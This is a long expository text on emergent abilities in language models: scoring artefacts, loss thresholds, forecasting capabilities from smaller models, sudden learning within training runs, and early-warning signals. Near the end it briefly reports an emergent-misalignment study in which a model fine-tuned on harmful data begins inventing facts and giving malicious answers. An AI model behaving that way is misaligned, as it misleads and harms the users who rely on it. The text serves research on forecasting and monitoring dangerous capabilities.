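In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. They called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". By that definition, nobody could have predicted an emergent ability just by extending the smaller models' scores.

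One example is arithmetic. The models saw two solved problems, then had to add or subtract three-digit numbers or multiply two-digit ones. Smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero even as their training compute rose by several orders of magnitude. The version with 13 billion parameters, trained with about 2 × 10²² FLOP, did far better. In Google's LaMDA family, the jump came at a larger scale, with 68 billion parameters and 10²³ FLOP. Only the largest GPT-3, trained with about 13 times as much compute as the 13-billion-parameter version, could add four- or five-digit numbers.

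Flat scores misled even GPT-3's developers. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, their largest model did no better than chance when given one example. They suspected the network's design was the cause and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. But Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design as GPT-3, using about eight times as much training compute.

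The scale at which an ability appears also depends on how developers train the model. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3 and LaMDA models more than twice that size did not. Better data and a different way of splitting up digits may explain the difference. A threshold such as 2 × 10²² FLOP therefore applies to only one family of models, and a later family may need much less compute.

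The team already suspected that scoring rules caused some of the jumps. On six tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved steadily in small models whose scores hadn't risen. They thought scoring rules were only part of the explanation, because scores also jumped on multiple-choice questions, which don't require a long answer that one mistake could spoil.

### Fifty steps in a row

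Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned that suspicion into a general argument. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the answer has L tokens. If the test gives credit only when every token is right, the expected score is roughly

accuracy ≈ p^L.

A small, steady rise in p can then produce a sudden rise in the score. For a task that needs 50 correct steps:

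| Accuracy per step | Chance of getting all 50 right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 7.7% |
| 97% | 22% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

When the model's accuracy per step rises by a tenth, from 90% to 99%, its success rate on the whole task rises by a factor of more than 100. This gain can look like a new ability, as in the 20-step example for reinforcement learning.

The formula assumes that every step is equally hard and independent of the others, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is untrue. A model that corrects its own mistakes will do better than the formula predicts. If it gets 90% of steps right at first and then corrects half of its errors, its effective accuracy rises to 95% per step, and it completes a 50-step task about 15 times as often.

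To test the argument, the team scored GPT-3's answers to two arithmetic tasks in two ways. Scores on the longer sums jumped when they gave credit only for completely correct answers, but the models improved smoothly with size when they counted the wrong tokens in the same answers.

They also gave the models more problems, because a short test can't distinguish a low success rate from zero. A model that succeeds 0.5% of the time has about a 60% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 problems. With enough problems, even the smallest GPT-3 model performed above chance. The team also produced jumps on purpose in image models, which weren't known for them. A network's accuracy on single handwritten characters rose gradually with its size, but its score seemed to jump with size when it got credit only for classifying several characters in a row without a mistake.

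On BIG-Bench, a collection of at least 220 tasks, two scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the jumps that Wei had labelled by hand. One requires the model's answer to match the right one exactly. The other gives a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. With about 40 scoring rules per task and about ten model families, there are some 88,000 combinations, and a few will probably show a sudden jump by chance.

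The team's automatic measure of emergence is less convincing. It divides the range of test scores by a typical step between neighbouring models, so a single huge step may not produce a high value. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, objects that a series such as 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below the threshold. The team's formula gives that series a value of 8.5, on a chart that extends to 600.

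The GPT-3 evidence also has a gap, because outsiders had access to only four sizes, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. The measurements fit a smooth curve, but nobody could check what happened between those two sizes. Schaeffer and colleagues claim that some reported cases of emergent abilities came from the analysis, but they don't claim that language models never show such abilities.

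### Jumps that matter anyway

Changing the scoring rule makes progress easier to predict, but it doesn't make the jump in usefulness any smaller. If an employer wants a 50-step job done unsupervised, a model with 90% accuracy per step is almost useless, while one with 99% may be worth paying for. An all-or-nothing score therefore reflects a model's value to the employer better than per-step accuracy does. It also reflects danger better when a single error would make a harmful task fail, as it might in a long break-in to a computer network. Schaeffer and colleagues allow for this, writing that the best measure arguably depends on what people want.

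A developer can get earlier warning by tracking the model's accuracy per step. At 95% accuracy per step, the model still fails the whole task more than nine times in ten, but the table shows how close it is to succeeding regularly. Steps are easy to mark in a sum, where every digit has a known right answer, but harder to mark in a research project or a break-in, where there are many possible routes and a step that looks wrong may turn out to be a useful detour.

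Low success rates can matter too, if failed attempts have no consequences. A model that completes a task 0.5% of the time has a 63% chance of completing it at least once in 200 attempts. Someone searching for a flaw in software on their own computer can make those attempts unnoticed, whereas an intruder in a monitored network may get only one attempt. The same score can therefore imply different levels of risk for different kinds of misuse.

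### A threshold in the loss

Wei's team compared models by size and compute, which are imperfect guides to how much a model has learned. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by pretraining loss instead. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whether they were small and trained on a lot of text or large and trained on less.

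On eight of the 12 tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions, and grade-school math problems in each language. The 28 smaller models, which saw at most 500 billion tokens each, never scored above chance on them. The question format can't explain the difference, because one of the other eight tests also used multiple-choice questions with solved examples. Du and colleagues suggest that the four tests are harder.

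They then checked whether the scoring rule had produced the threshold. On the two exam tests, they looked at the probability the model gave to the right option, which can rise by any amount. This probability also began to rise at around 2.2. They then used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. This score improved even before the threshold, which seems to support Schaeffer's side.

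But a model can improve (lower) its Brier score without learning any answers. With four options, a model that gives 100% to one random option averages 1.5, and one that gives 25% to each gets 0.75. The models in Du's experiment did no better than 0.75 before the threshold, so they may have learned only to be less sure of their guesses. Such a change may also explain some of the smooth curves in Schaeffer's paper, which used the Brier score to remove jumps from LaMDA's results.

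Du and colleagues therefore define an ability as emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. If the amount of text is fixed, they can convert a threshold in loss into a threshold in size:

N ≥ N₀ (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

Here η is the loss at which the ability appears, L∞ is the loss an infinitely large model would still have, and N₀ and α are constants that describe how fast the loss falls with model size. With α at about 0.35, as in the corrected Chinchilla formula, an ability whose η is half as far from L∞ needs a model about seven times as large. Two abilities that appear at slightly different losses can therefore need models of very different sizes.

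Their evidence shows a bend in the curve more clearly than a jump, because scores climb gradually once the loss falls below 2.2. The team also tested the continuous measures only on the exam questions, so the mathematics results may still be partly due to all-or-nothing scoring. Nobody can apply the 2.2 figure to another developer's model, because the loss depends on the text and on how the developer divides it into tokens. K2-Horizon's loss of 0.41 at the end of mid-training therefore does not mean that it passed this threshold long ago, although its test scores clearly show that it has these abilities.

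Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, thinks that looking at loss helps to resolve the dispute because it shifts attention from model size to what happens in training. Small experiments have also found sharp divisions that remain under continuous scoring. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found them within one run, and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found them between runs with different random seeds. *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

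Lu and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), attribute the abilities reported in larger models to memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning, which is a model's use of the examples in its prompt. If they are right, better use of examples could raise scores on many tests at once, and a list of dozens of emergent abilities would exaggerate how many separate things had changed.

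### What would prove the claim wrong?

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) raise a philosophical objection to strong claims about emergence. They distinguish the weak scaling hypothesis, that loss falls as a power law, from the strong one, that new abilities unexpectedly appear as it falls. Branwen used the same names for different ideas. The weak hypothesis is easy to refute in principle, since the loss could stop falling, but they find it uninteresting unless a lower loss brings new abilities.

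The claim that new abilities will emerge can't be proved wrong, because it leaves open which abilities and when. Supporters can count any surprising skill in the next model as confirmation, and if there is none, they can say that the threshold lies further on. Defining emergent abilities as unpredictable makes this worse, because an ability that someone forecast correctly would no longer qualify.

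Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also doubt that researchers know what their tests measure. People who do well on one kind of reasoning test tend to do well on others, so psychologists have reason to think that the scores share an underlying cause. Language models' scores on IQ tests don't correlate the way people's do, so a model's IQ may mean very little. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that researchers use a variety of scoring rules and register their hypotheses before they see the results.

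The objection holds against the general claim that scale will bring surprises. It also holds against a warning that some dangerous ability may appear without notice, if the warning is treated as a prediction, though the warning can still be a good reason to test for particular abilities. The objection doesn't apply to more specific claims. For example, PaLM's result on Word in Context counted against the suggestion that GPT-3's design was holding it back on that task. Du's threshold would be wrong if a model trained on the same text to a loss of 2.0 still did no better than guessing on the exam questions.

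### Forecasting GPT-4

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. It made the prediction shortly after the main training run began, by fitting a power law to the losses of smaller models trained with the same methods and at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

A forecast of ability is harder, and OpenAI chose HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and registered its predictions before training finished. For a group of problems P, it fitted

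−average over P of log(pass rate) = αC^(−k),

where C is training compute and α and k are positive constants.

Taking the logarithm of the pass rate removes the jump shown in the 50-step table. If the pass rate is p^L, where p is the accuracy per step and L is the number of steps, its logarithm is L × log p. As accuracy per step rises from 90% to 99%, the pass rate rises from 0.5% to 61%, while its negative natural logarithm falls from 5.3 to 0.5, about the same tenfold fall as in the error rate per step. A forecaster who can measure the small model's 0.5% accurately has a much better chance of predicting the large model's 61%.

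Measuring a low pass rate takes many attempts. At a pass rate of 0.5%, 10,000 attempts give about 50 successes, enough for a reasonable estimate. At 80% accuracy per step, a model would complete a 50-step problem only about once in 70,000 attempts. If a model never solves a problem, the logarithm of its pass rate is undefined, so OpenAI restricted the method to problems that every model in the comparison could solve at least once, given a large number of attempts.

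OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report shows the forecast for the third-easiest group, which was very accurate. OpenAI says its forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 scored below the forecast on the easiest problems.

OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 is the best public evidence that a developer can predict an ability from much smaller models. It covers only tasks that the small models could already do occasionally, so it shows that a developer can forecast how reliable an existing ability will become. The excluded problems are closer to what people mean by a new ability. OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's size and compute, so no one else can repeat the forecast.

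OpenAI wrote that some abilities remained hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by the odds at the time instead of by its outcome. OpenAI's earlier models had done worse on this test as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so a forecast extended from the earlier results would have got the direction wrong. The published forecasts also do not cover the result that attracted the most attention, a simulated bar exam on which GPT-4 scored in the top 10% of test takers and GPT-3.5 in the bottom 10%.

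### Why exam scores resist forecasting

Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast, even though the answers are short and small models get some right. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) explains that the score depends on whether the right option gets more probability than each of the wrong ones. The probability of the right answer tends to rise fairly steadily with scale, but forecasting the score also requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers.

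Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 30% and the most plausible wrong option 25%, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives them 40% and 45%. It gets the question wrong despite giving the right option a higher probability than the small model did, because it has also learned what makes the wrong option plausible. To forecast the score, a developer would have to predict how the probabilities of the wrong options change on each question, as well as that of the right option.

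Tests that require the model to write out an answer avoid this problem, and more recent work has measured how far ahead their results can be predicted. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits a curve similar to OpenAI's, with an added constant for the part of the failure rate that compute doesn't remove. The researchers tested the curve by using models trained with less compute to predict the score of the one trained with the most, which they already had. On the benchmark they examined, the forecasts were useful when the other models had used at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. With only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

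### Bringing an ability forward

None of these methods helps much with a task on which every available model is at chance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) got a signal from such models by fine-tuning them on examples of the task. This brought out the ability in models too weak to show it from a prompt alone. The more examples they used, the less scale a model needed to score above chance.

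The team repeated this with different amounts of data and recorded the "elbow", the point where the flat line of scores starts to rise. They modelled it as

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C,

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are fitted constants (C here is not compute). They then extended the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt. The result is an estimate, with a margin of error, of where the ability will appear in models without any fine-tuning on the task.

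In some cases, the method correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. Epoch AI measured compute for frontier runs growing 3.6-fold a year, and at that rate a fourfold increase gives about 13 months' notice. A fourfold increase is also much smaller than the hundredfold step that used to separate numbered GPT models. A developer also has to choose the task and collect examples of it in advance, so the method can't reveal an ability that nobody thought to look for.

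| Forecast | What it predicts | Largest tested gap in compute | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Loss | 10,000 times | Same training methods at every size |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Pass rate on short programs | 1,000 times | Small models must sometimes succeed |
| *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* | Pass rate on written answers | About 100 times for useful forecasts | One benchmark, with the result already known |
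| *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* | Whether an ability has appeared | 4 times | Works in some cases, for a task chosen in advance |

The tests used different models and tasks, so the gaps aren't strictly comparable. Still, forecasters have had the most success predicting loss, though it is the least informative measure of what a model can do. They have had the least success predicting the first appearance of an ability.

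All four methods predict the effect of more pretraining. In 2023 that was most of what a developer needed to predict, at least for exams. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, on average, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, the post-training used at the time. Three years later, post-training nearly doubled the Terminal-Bench score of K2-Horizon's flagship. A forecast based on pretraining compute alone would be the same before and after post-training, despite the large difference in scores. The curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning is only a start on predicting such gains.

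## Sudden learning inside a single training run

Comparing finished models can't show when during training they gained an ability. A model that passes a test at the end may have improved slowly for weeks or gained the ability in an afternoon, and its loss curve could look much the same in both cases. Researchers have tested many checkpoints from the same run and found clear cases of abrupt learning, mostly in small models. In a few cases, they have also worked out what changed inside the network.

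### Why the average hides a jump

Most abilities matter for very few of the tokens that the loss averages over. Suppose an ability helps with one token in 100,000, and within a few hours of training the model raises the probability it gives the right token in those places from 1% to 90%. The loss on those tokens, measured in nats (natural-logarithm units), falls from −ln 0.01 = 4.61 to −ln 0.9 = 0.11. The average over all tokens falls by only 4.5 / 100,000 = 0.000045. In the last stage of K2-Horizon's mid-training, the loss fell by 0.04, about 900 times as much.

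Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that the whole loss curve consists of jumps like this. In their model, a network learns separate skills and facts, which they call quanta. It has either learned a quantum or not, and it learns the most useful ones first. The share of tokens that the k-th quantum helps with follows a power law:

p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1)).

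If each quantum lowers the loss on its own tokens by the same amount, the reducible loss after n quanta is proportional to n^(−α). This is a smooth power law like those researchers have measured, although the loss drops in a jump each time the network learns a quantum. The team also assumes that the time to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/p_k, because the network gets less practice at rarer skills.

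Here is an example with α = 1 and a fall of 4.5 nats on each token that a skill helps with:

| Skill | Share of tokens it helps with | Learning time, relative to the first skill | Fall in average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 61% | 1 | 2.7 |
| 10th | 0.61% | 100 | 0.027 |
| 100th | 0.0061% | 10,000 | 0.00027 |
| 1,000th | 0.000061% | 1,000,000 | 0.0000027 |

Learning the 100th skill removes about 1% of the remaining reducible loss, and learning the 1,000th removes about 0.1%. The loss curve therefore gets smoother over the run, even though the model still learns each skill all at once.

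The team built a task that works this way, made up of 500 subtasks. In each one, a small network had to classify the number of ones among three particular bits out of 100 as odd or even. Some subtasks came up far more often than others. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the average loss fell smoothly.

The pattern is less clear in real language. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about ten million tokens in models of different sizes from Pythia, a family of open models published for research on training. The loss dropped sharply at one particular size on some tokens, but on most it improved at several sizes, which fits the theory only if many quanta contribute to predicting the same token. The team says its riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and accepts that a gradual process might explain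 the data more simply. Some of the sharp drops could also be noise, because there was only one run at each size.

The order of learning is uncertain too. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps, and proposes a "domino" model in which some skills begin to form only after others are complete. But any run in which a model learns many small things at different times will have a smooth loss curve, in whatever order it learns them and whether or not it learns each one suddenly.

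### Induction heads

The best-documented ability that language models gain suddenly is continuing patterns from earlier in a passage. It involves attention heads, the units that determine which earlier tokens the network uses when it processes each new one. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just processed "Mrs" again. One head has already copied information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "Dursley" also holds information about "Mrs". A head in a later layer, called an induction head, uses that information to pick out "Dursley" and raises the probability that it comes next. The same procedure works for any pair of tokens, even random ones, so it doesn't rely on a stored list of phrases.

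*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 transformers during training. It measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a passage than the 50th. The difference was less than 0.15 nats until a model had been trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it was roughly 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training in models of many sizes. Induction heads formed over the same period in which the difference grew.

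This jump was big enough to appear as a small bump in the training loss, the only place where the curve wasn't convex. Repeated names and phrases are common in text, so the new skill affected many predictions at once. But Olsson and colleagues note that many behaviours that interest people, such as arithmetic, "would be microscopic on the loss curve".

The change was visible in the model's predictions of single tokens. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the model became much better at completing repeats of the name "Dursleys". It became worse at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because it now predicted another "Mrs Dursley".

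The two heads have to be in different layers, and models with a single layer never made the jump. When the team changed the design so that each head could also use information about the preceding token directly, one-layer models made the jump and deeper ones made it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. The evidence is weaker for large models, because the team had only 15 snapshots of each from training and didn't try removing the heads. Induction heads probably help large models pick up a task from examples in the prompt, but it is less certain that they explain most of this ability.

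A developer could easily miss a change this fast. K2-Horizon's flagship trained on about 34 million tokens per step, so the window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens would cover roughly steps 74 to 147. If the flagship's induction heads formed after the same amount of text, the change was over before the first checkpoint, which came at about step 250.

### Grokking

In 2022, Power, Burda and colleagues described a longer delay in *Grokking*. They trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters to divide in arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. They trained it on half of all possible divisions and tested it on the rest. The network got nearly all the training examples right in fewer than 1,000 steps. It made almost no progress on the test examples until about step 100,000, and needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. The team named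 this late generalisation "grokking".

The delay depends on how much data the network has. On a related task, when the network trained on 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the median delay by 40–50%. When the network had plenty of data, its training and test scores rose together.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens during the wait. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 on 30% of all the pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those pairs, and about 10,000 passes through the data later it could also add the others. The team then took the finished network apart. It had learned to treat each number as an angle on a circle and to add the angles. For each possible answer c, it computed

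cos(w(a + b − c)), with w = 2πk/113,

which is largest when c is the right answer. With a single value of k, some wrong answers score almost as high. The network used five values and added the results, so only the right answer scored high on all of them.

Because the researchers knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it was present at any point in training. One measure tests how well the network does with only the five key frequencies, and the other tests how well it does without them. Both changed steadily long before the test score moved. The network first memorised the training pairs, then gradually built the general algorithm alongside the memorised answers. The test score jumped only after the algorithm was in place, when weight decay, a constant pressure towards smaller parameters, removed the memorised answers.

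This is the best evidence that an ability can build up inside a network while the network fails every test of it. But it comes from a one-layer network and a problem with only 12,769 possible sums. A network that sees the same few thousand examples thousands of times can do very well on them by memorising them. In a large pretraining run, a language model sees most of its text only once or a few times, so memorising individual passages helps it much less. *Omnigrok* (2022) produced grokking with images, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was usually less dramatic and required a slightly unusual set-up.

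The gradual build-up doesn't seem to require memorisation. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes networks that trained on each example only once and did badly on both training and test examples before suddenly mastering the whole task. While their performance was flat, they gradually learned internal features that had not yet improved their answers.

### The same ability at different times

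Pythia's developers published many checkpoints from each run and repeated the runs with different random seeds, which change a model's starting parameters. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues tested models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. They tested four simple abilities: copying a string, completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence is receiving something.

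Models of the same size learned the same ability at very different times. Some of the smaller models never learned the copying task, but all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. Larger models also tended to learn earlier. When a model learned an ability, the probability it gave the right token went from very low to high between one checkpoint and the next. Probability is a continuous measure, so an all-or-nothing scoring rule can't have produced these jumps.

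To find out what had changed, the team took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first checkpoint that solved a task and put them into the checkpoint before it, leaving everything else in the earlier model unchanged. This recovered most of the gain. The earlier model already had nearly everything it needed for the task, but its attention heads were attending to the wrong tokens.

The right pattern is often sparse: only a few of the many tokens matter. This makes learning abrupt in the odd-or-even task. If three bits determine the answer, a head that finds two of them can predict no better than chance, so the network gets very little signal until it finds the third. The team trained a one-layer transformer on 16 such problems at once. The loss fell in a series of sudden drops, and in the one they examined, two heads had together found the right bits for one problem. When the researchers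 nudged the heads towards the right bits from the start, the network learned smoothly and almost at once. Longer inputs made the search harder. On another task, networks given rows of 512 cells made no progress in 10,000 training steps without the nudge, but learned quickly with it.

The later checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart (0.7% of the run, or about two billion tokens), so a gain that looks abrupt could have been spread evenly over that interval. Each main test also used only one prompt. The model succeeded on different prompts for the same task at different points in training, so its average score on a larger test would rise more gradually than its score on any one prompt.

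The variation between seeds may matter more to developers than the abruptness of learning. A company that recorded when its last model learned something can't assume the next one will learn it at the same point, even with the same design and data. Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models learned more reliably, so the problem may shrink as models grow. But the largest models they studied were hundreds of times smaller than K2-Horizon's flagship.

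### When attention circuits form

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked attention heads in three somewhat larger models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model with about one billion active parameters. The models had at least three strong induction heads each after being trained on 6, 23 and 20 billion tokens, respectively. By Xu's measure, the circuits formed within the first 0.3–2.1% of training in all three.

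Many heads later became attention sinks, directing most of their attention to the first token regardless of the text. In OLMo, the share of such heads rose from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints. Those checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, half of Pythia's training run, so the change could have been fairly slow, though Xu calls it a sharp transition. In OLMoE, which was trained on the same collection of text, the share rose gradually.

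The heads that performed the copying also changed during training. Only about a third of the heads that did it either when the ability first appeared or at the end of training did it at both points. In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads lost the pattern almost completely. A developer who kept monitoring the heads that mattered in an early checkpoint would therefore have ended up watching some that no longer mattered, although the model could still do the task.

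### Flat rewards, then rapid gains

Reinforcement learning can produce sudden gains for another reason. A model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, so it has more to learn from as its success rate rises. With 16 attempts per problem and a success rate of 0.01%, only about one group in 625 contains a success. That rises to one in seven at a success rate of 1%, and four in five at 10%.

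In a simple model of sudden learning, each training step raises the success rate p by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), the variance of a pass-or-fail reward. If a run takes 300 steps to go from 0.01% to 99%, the success rate reaches 1% at about step 100 and 50% at about step 200. A chart of the scores would look flat and then climb steeply, even though the odds of success, p/(1 − p), grew about a hundredfold in each third of the run.

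Yiyou Sun and colleagues reported such a curve in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025). They generated families of programming problems, including some that the starting model never solved in many attempts. After a long period of training with almost no reward, the model's accuracy rose abruptly to near-perfect. The model needed help, such as a warm-up stage with finer-grained rewards, which let it learn before it could solve a whole problem. The result is evidence that reinforcement learning can sometimes add an ability, though the model remained weak on problems that called for a different kind of solution.

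DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without worked demonstrations, improved from the start. Its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0% over thousands of steps. The base model could already solve some of these problems, so there were correct answers to reward from the beginning. DeepSeek also described an "aha moment", when an intermediate version of the model stopped partway through a solution to reconsider its approach, but a single example can't show how quickly that habit developed.

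Fast learning also occurs in games. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself. According to Nanda and colleagues, earlier research found that it picked up many human chess concepts between training steps 10,000 and 30,000.

Sudden gains are easier to notice in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, at least on the tasks the model is practising, because the reward is a test score that the system calculates at every step. But the reward doesn't directly measure other abilities that the practice might improve. For example, a model that trains on repairing software may also get better at finding flaws to exploit.

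### How far this carries to frontier runs

None of these studies examined a frontier model at closely spaced checkpoints. The clearest demonstrations come from toy problems or from language models with at most 410 million parameters, and Xu's three larger models had only ten checkpoints each. Frontier developers rarely publish intermediate checkpoints. Even in the unusually open K2-Horizon project, the checkpoints kept for evaluation were about 170 billion tokens apart.

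The best-studied changes also happen very early. Induction heads form in the first few per cent of training, long before a model could do anything that would worry a safety team. The argument for late jumps relies on a more general account of how models learn. If rare skills take longer to learn, as in the quantization model, a long run should keep adding narrow skills until the end, with each having a smaller and smaller effect on the loss curve.

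A broad ability may develop differently. Breaking into a company's network, for example, requires knowledge of many programs, skill at writing code, and the ability to recover from mistakes. In Michaud's model, performance on a task improves gradually if the skills it draws on are learned at widely separated times, and suddenly only if they are learned close together. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites research on language-model checkpoints in which models learned the component tasks before the tasks that combine them. A developer who tested the components separately might therefore anticipate a complex ability, even if all-or-nothing scoring of the whole task showed a jump.

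Frontier models therefore probably learn many narrow skills abruptly, with no visible change in the loss. There is much less support for the idea that a broad and dangerous ability would suddenly go from absent to reliable.

### Could internal measures give warning?

Kendiukhov describes developmental interpretability as the study of how mechanisms form inside a network during training, rather than how they work afterwards. He argues that it could let developers spot the beginnings of unsafe behaviour and intervene before it is established. Grokking shows that such early detection is possible in principle, because the network's internal algorithm improved well before its test scores did. But Nanda and colleagues found the five key frequencies by analysing a finished network that they already knew could add. Someone watching the run live would not have known which frequencies to measure.

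Xu's signal requires less knowledge of the outcome. It measures how many independent directions a head's output varies in across a set of inputs, a number that tends to rise when the head starts to specialise. In Pythia 1B's strongest induction head, the signal had risen tenfold by 0.54 billion training tokens. The head showed little sign of the copying pattern at 1.07 billion tokens but showed it strongly at the next checkpoint, 6.3 billion. The signal therefore rose within a twelfth to a half of the tokens it took for the pattern to develop. In all ten of the final induction heads that Xu sampled, the signal had risen by the time the head passed the threshold for the pattern.

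However, Xu chose those heads because he knew what they would become. The signal also rises in heads that become attention sinks, and many of these rank above the induction heads when all heads are ranked by the signal. A rise can suggest that a head is becoming specialised, but a separate test is needed to find out what it is specialising in.

Probes have a similar weakness. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a network's internal activity, and they can apply it to any checkpoint. Kendiukhov points out that a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. A probe could therefore detect an ability early or raise a false alarm. Researchers also still have to decide in advance what to look for.

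A warning can also come from behaviour. Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on harmful data and tested it every two steps. When trained on bad medical advice, the model began to invent facts before it began to give malicious answers. Their slides give a lead of 18 to 22 checkpoints. But they also date the first malicious answers to steps 14–16, at most eight checkpoints into training, so the larger figure must describe something other than the first appearance of each trait. When the model was trained on flawed mathematics, invention rose sharply but malice stayed near zero, so the same warning sign would have been a false alarm. The team had chosen both traits in advance.

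Other researchers have proposed many early signs of grokking. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) cites studies of signs based on the geometry of the loss and on synchronisation between circuits, among others. In this research, the experimenter sets the task and knows what success will look like. None of the studies described here gave advance notice of an ability that the researchers were not already looking for.

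A method by Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2026) comes closest to addressing that problem. Baherwani and colleagues describe it as an unsupervised way to find breakthroughs hidden beneath a smooth loss curve. It splits the loss by groups of examples, so that a drop in one group is not hidden by the average. If a skill helps with one token in 100,000, a fixed sample of ten million tokens would contain about 100 relevant ones. A 4.5-nat drop in loss on those 100 would be obvious to anyone who knew which tokens to group together, and the method aims to find such groups automatically. It needs checkpoints from before and after a breakthrough to detect it, so it would shorten the delay in detection but not predict the breakthrough. Someone would then have to read the examples and work out what the model had learned to do.

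## Why a half-trained model is hard to test

A checkpoint saved halfway through pretraining may fail a test that the finished model will pass, partly because it still has more to learn. In *EvoLM* (2025), a study of small models at every stage of training, a model with 4 billion parameters solved 11.3% of mathematics problems after pretraining on 80 billion tokens, slightly fewer than a model a quarter of its size. After 160 billion tokens, it solved 22.0%. A checkpoint can also fail because it isn't ready for the test or because the test is poor.

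### Making a checkpoint testable

A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer or add three more questions, because many documents contain lists of questions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of a family of open models, says that the pretrained model "does not yet follow instructions". Meta taught the models to use tools in post-training, when it also introduced special tokens to mark where a message begins and ends and whether it goes to the user or to a program. A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining has not practiced using such a format, so it may fail an agent test before it reaches the difficult part of the task.

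For simple tests, developers can put a few solved problems in the prompt for the model to imitate, but on some tasks this reveals no progress. *Amuro and Char* (2024) followed a model through its checkpoints and found a group of tasks on which its score stayed constant throughout pretraining, however many examples the prompt contained. The researchers fine-tuned the checkpoints to find out what the model was learning about those tasks.

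Our team must therefore fine-tune its checkpoint and decide how thoroughly to do it. A short session on sample conversations will teach it the format, but the full post-training of K2-Horizon's flagship took 13.3 days and included reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used chess to study what reinforcement learning adds. Models were pretrained on human games, fine-tuned on examples of reasoning written as chess moves, and then trained on puzzles with reinforcement learning. On hard puzzles, this last step brought out correct moves that the fine-tuned models had almost never chosen. A team that tested only the fine-tuned models would probably have missed them.

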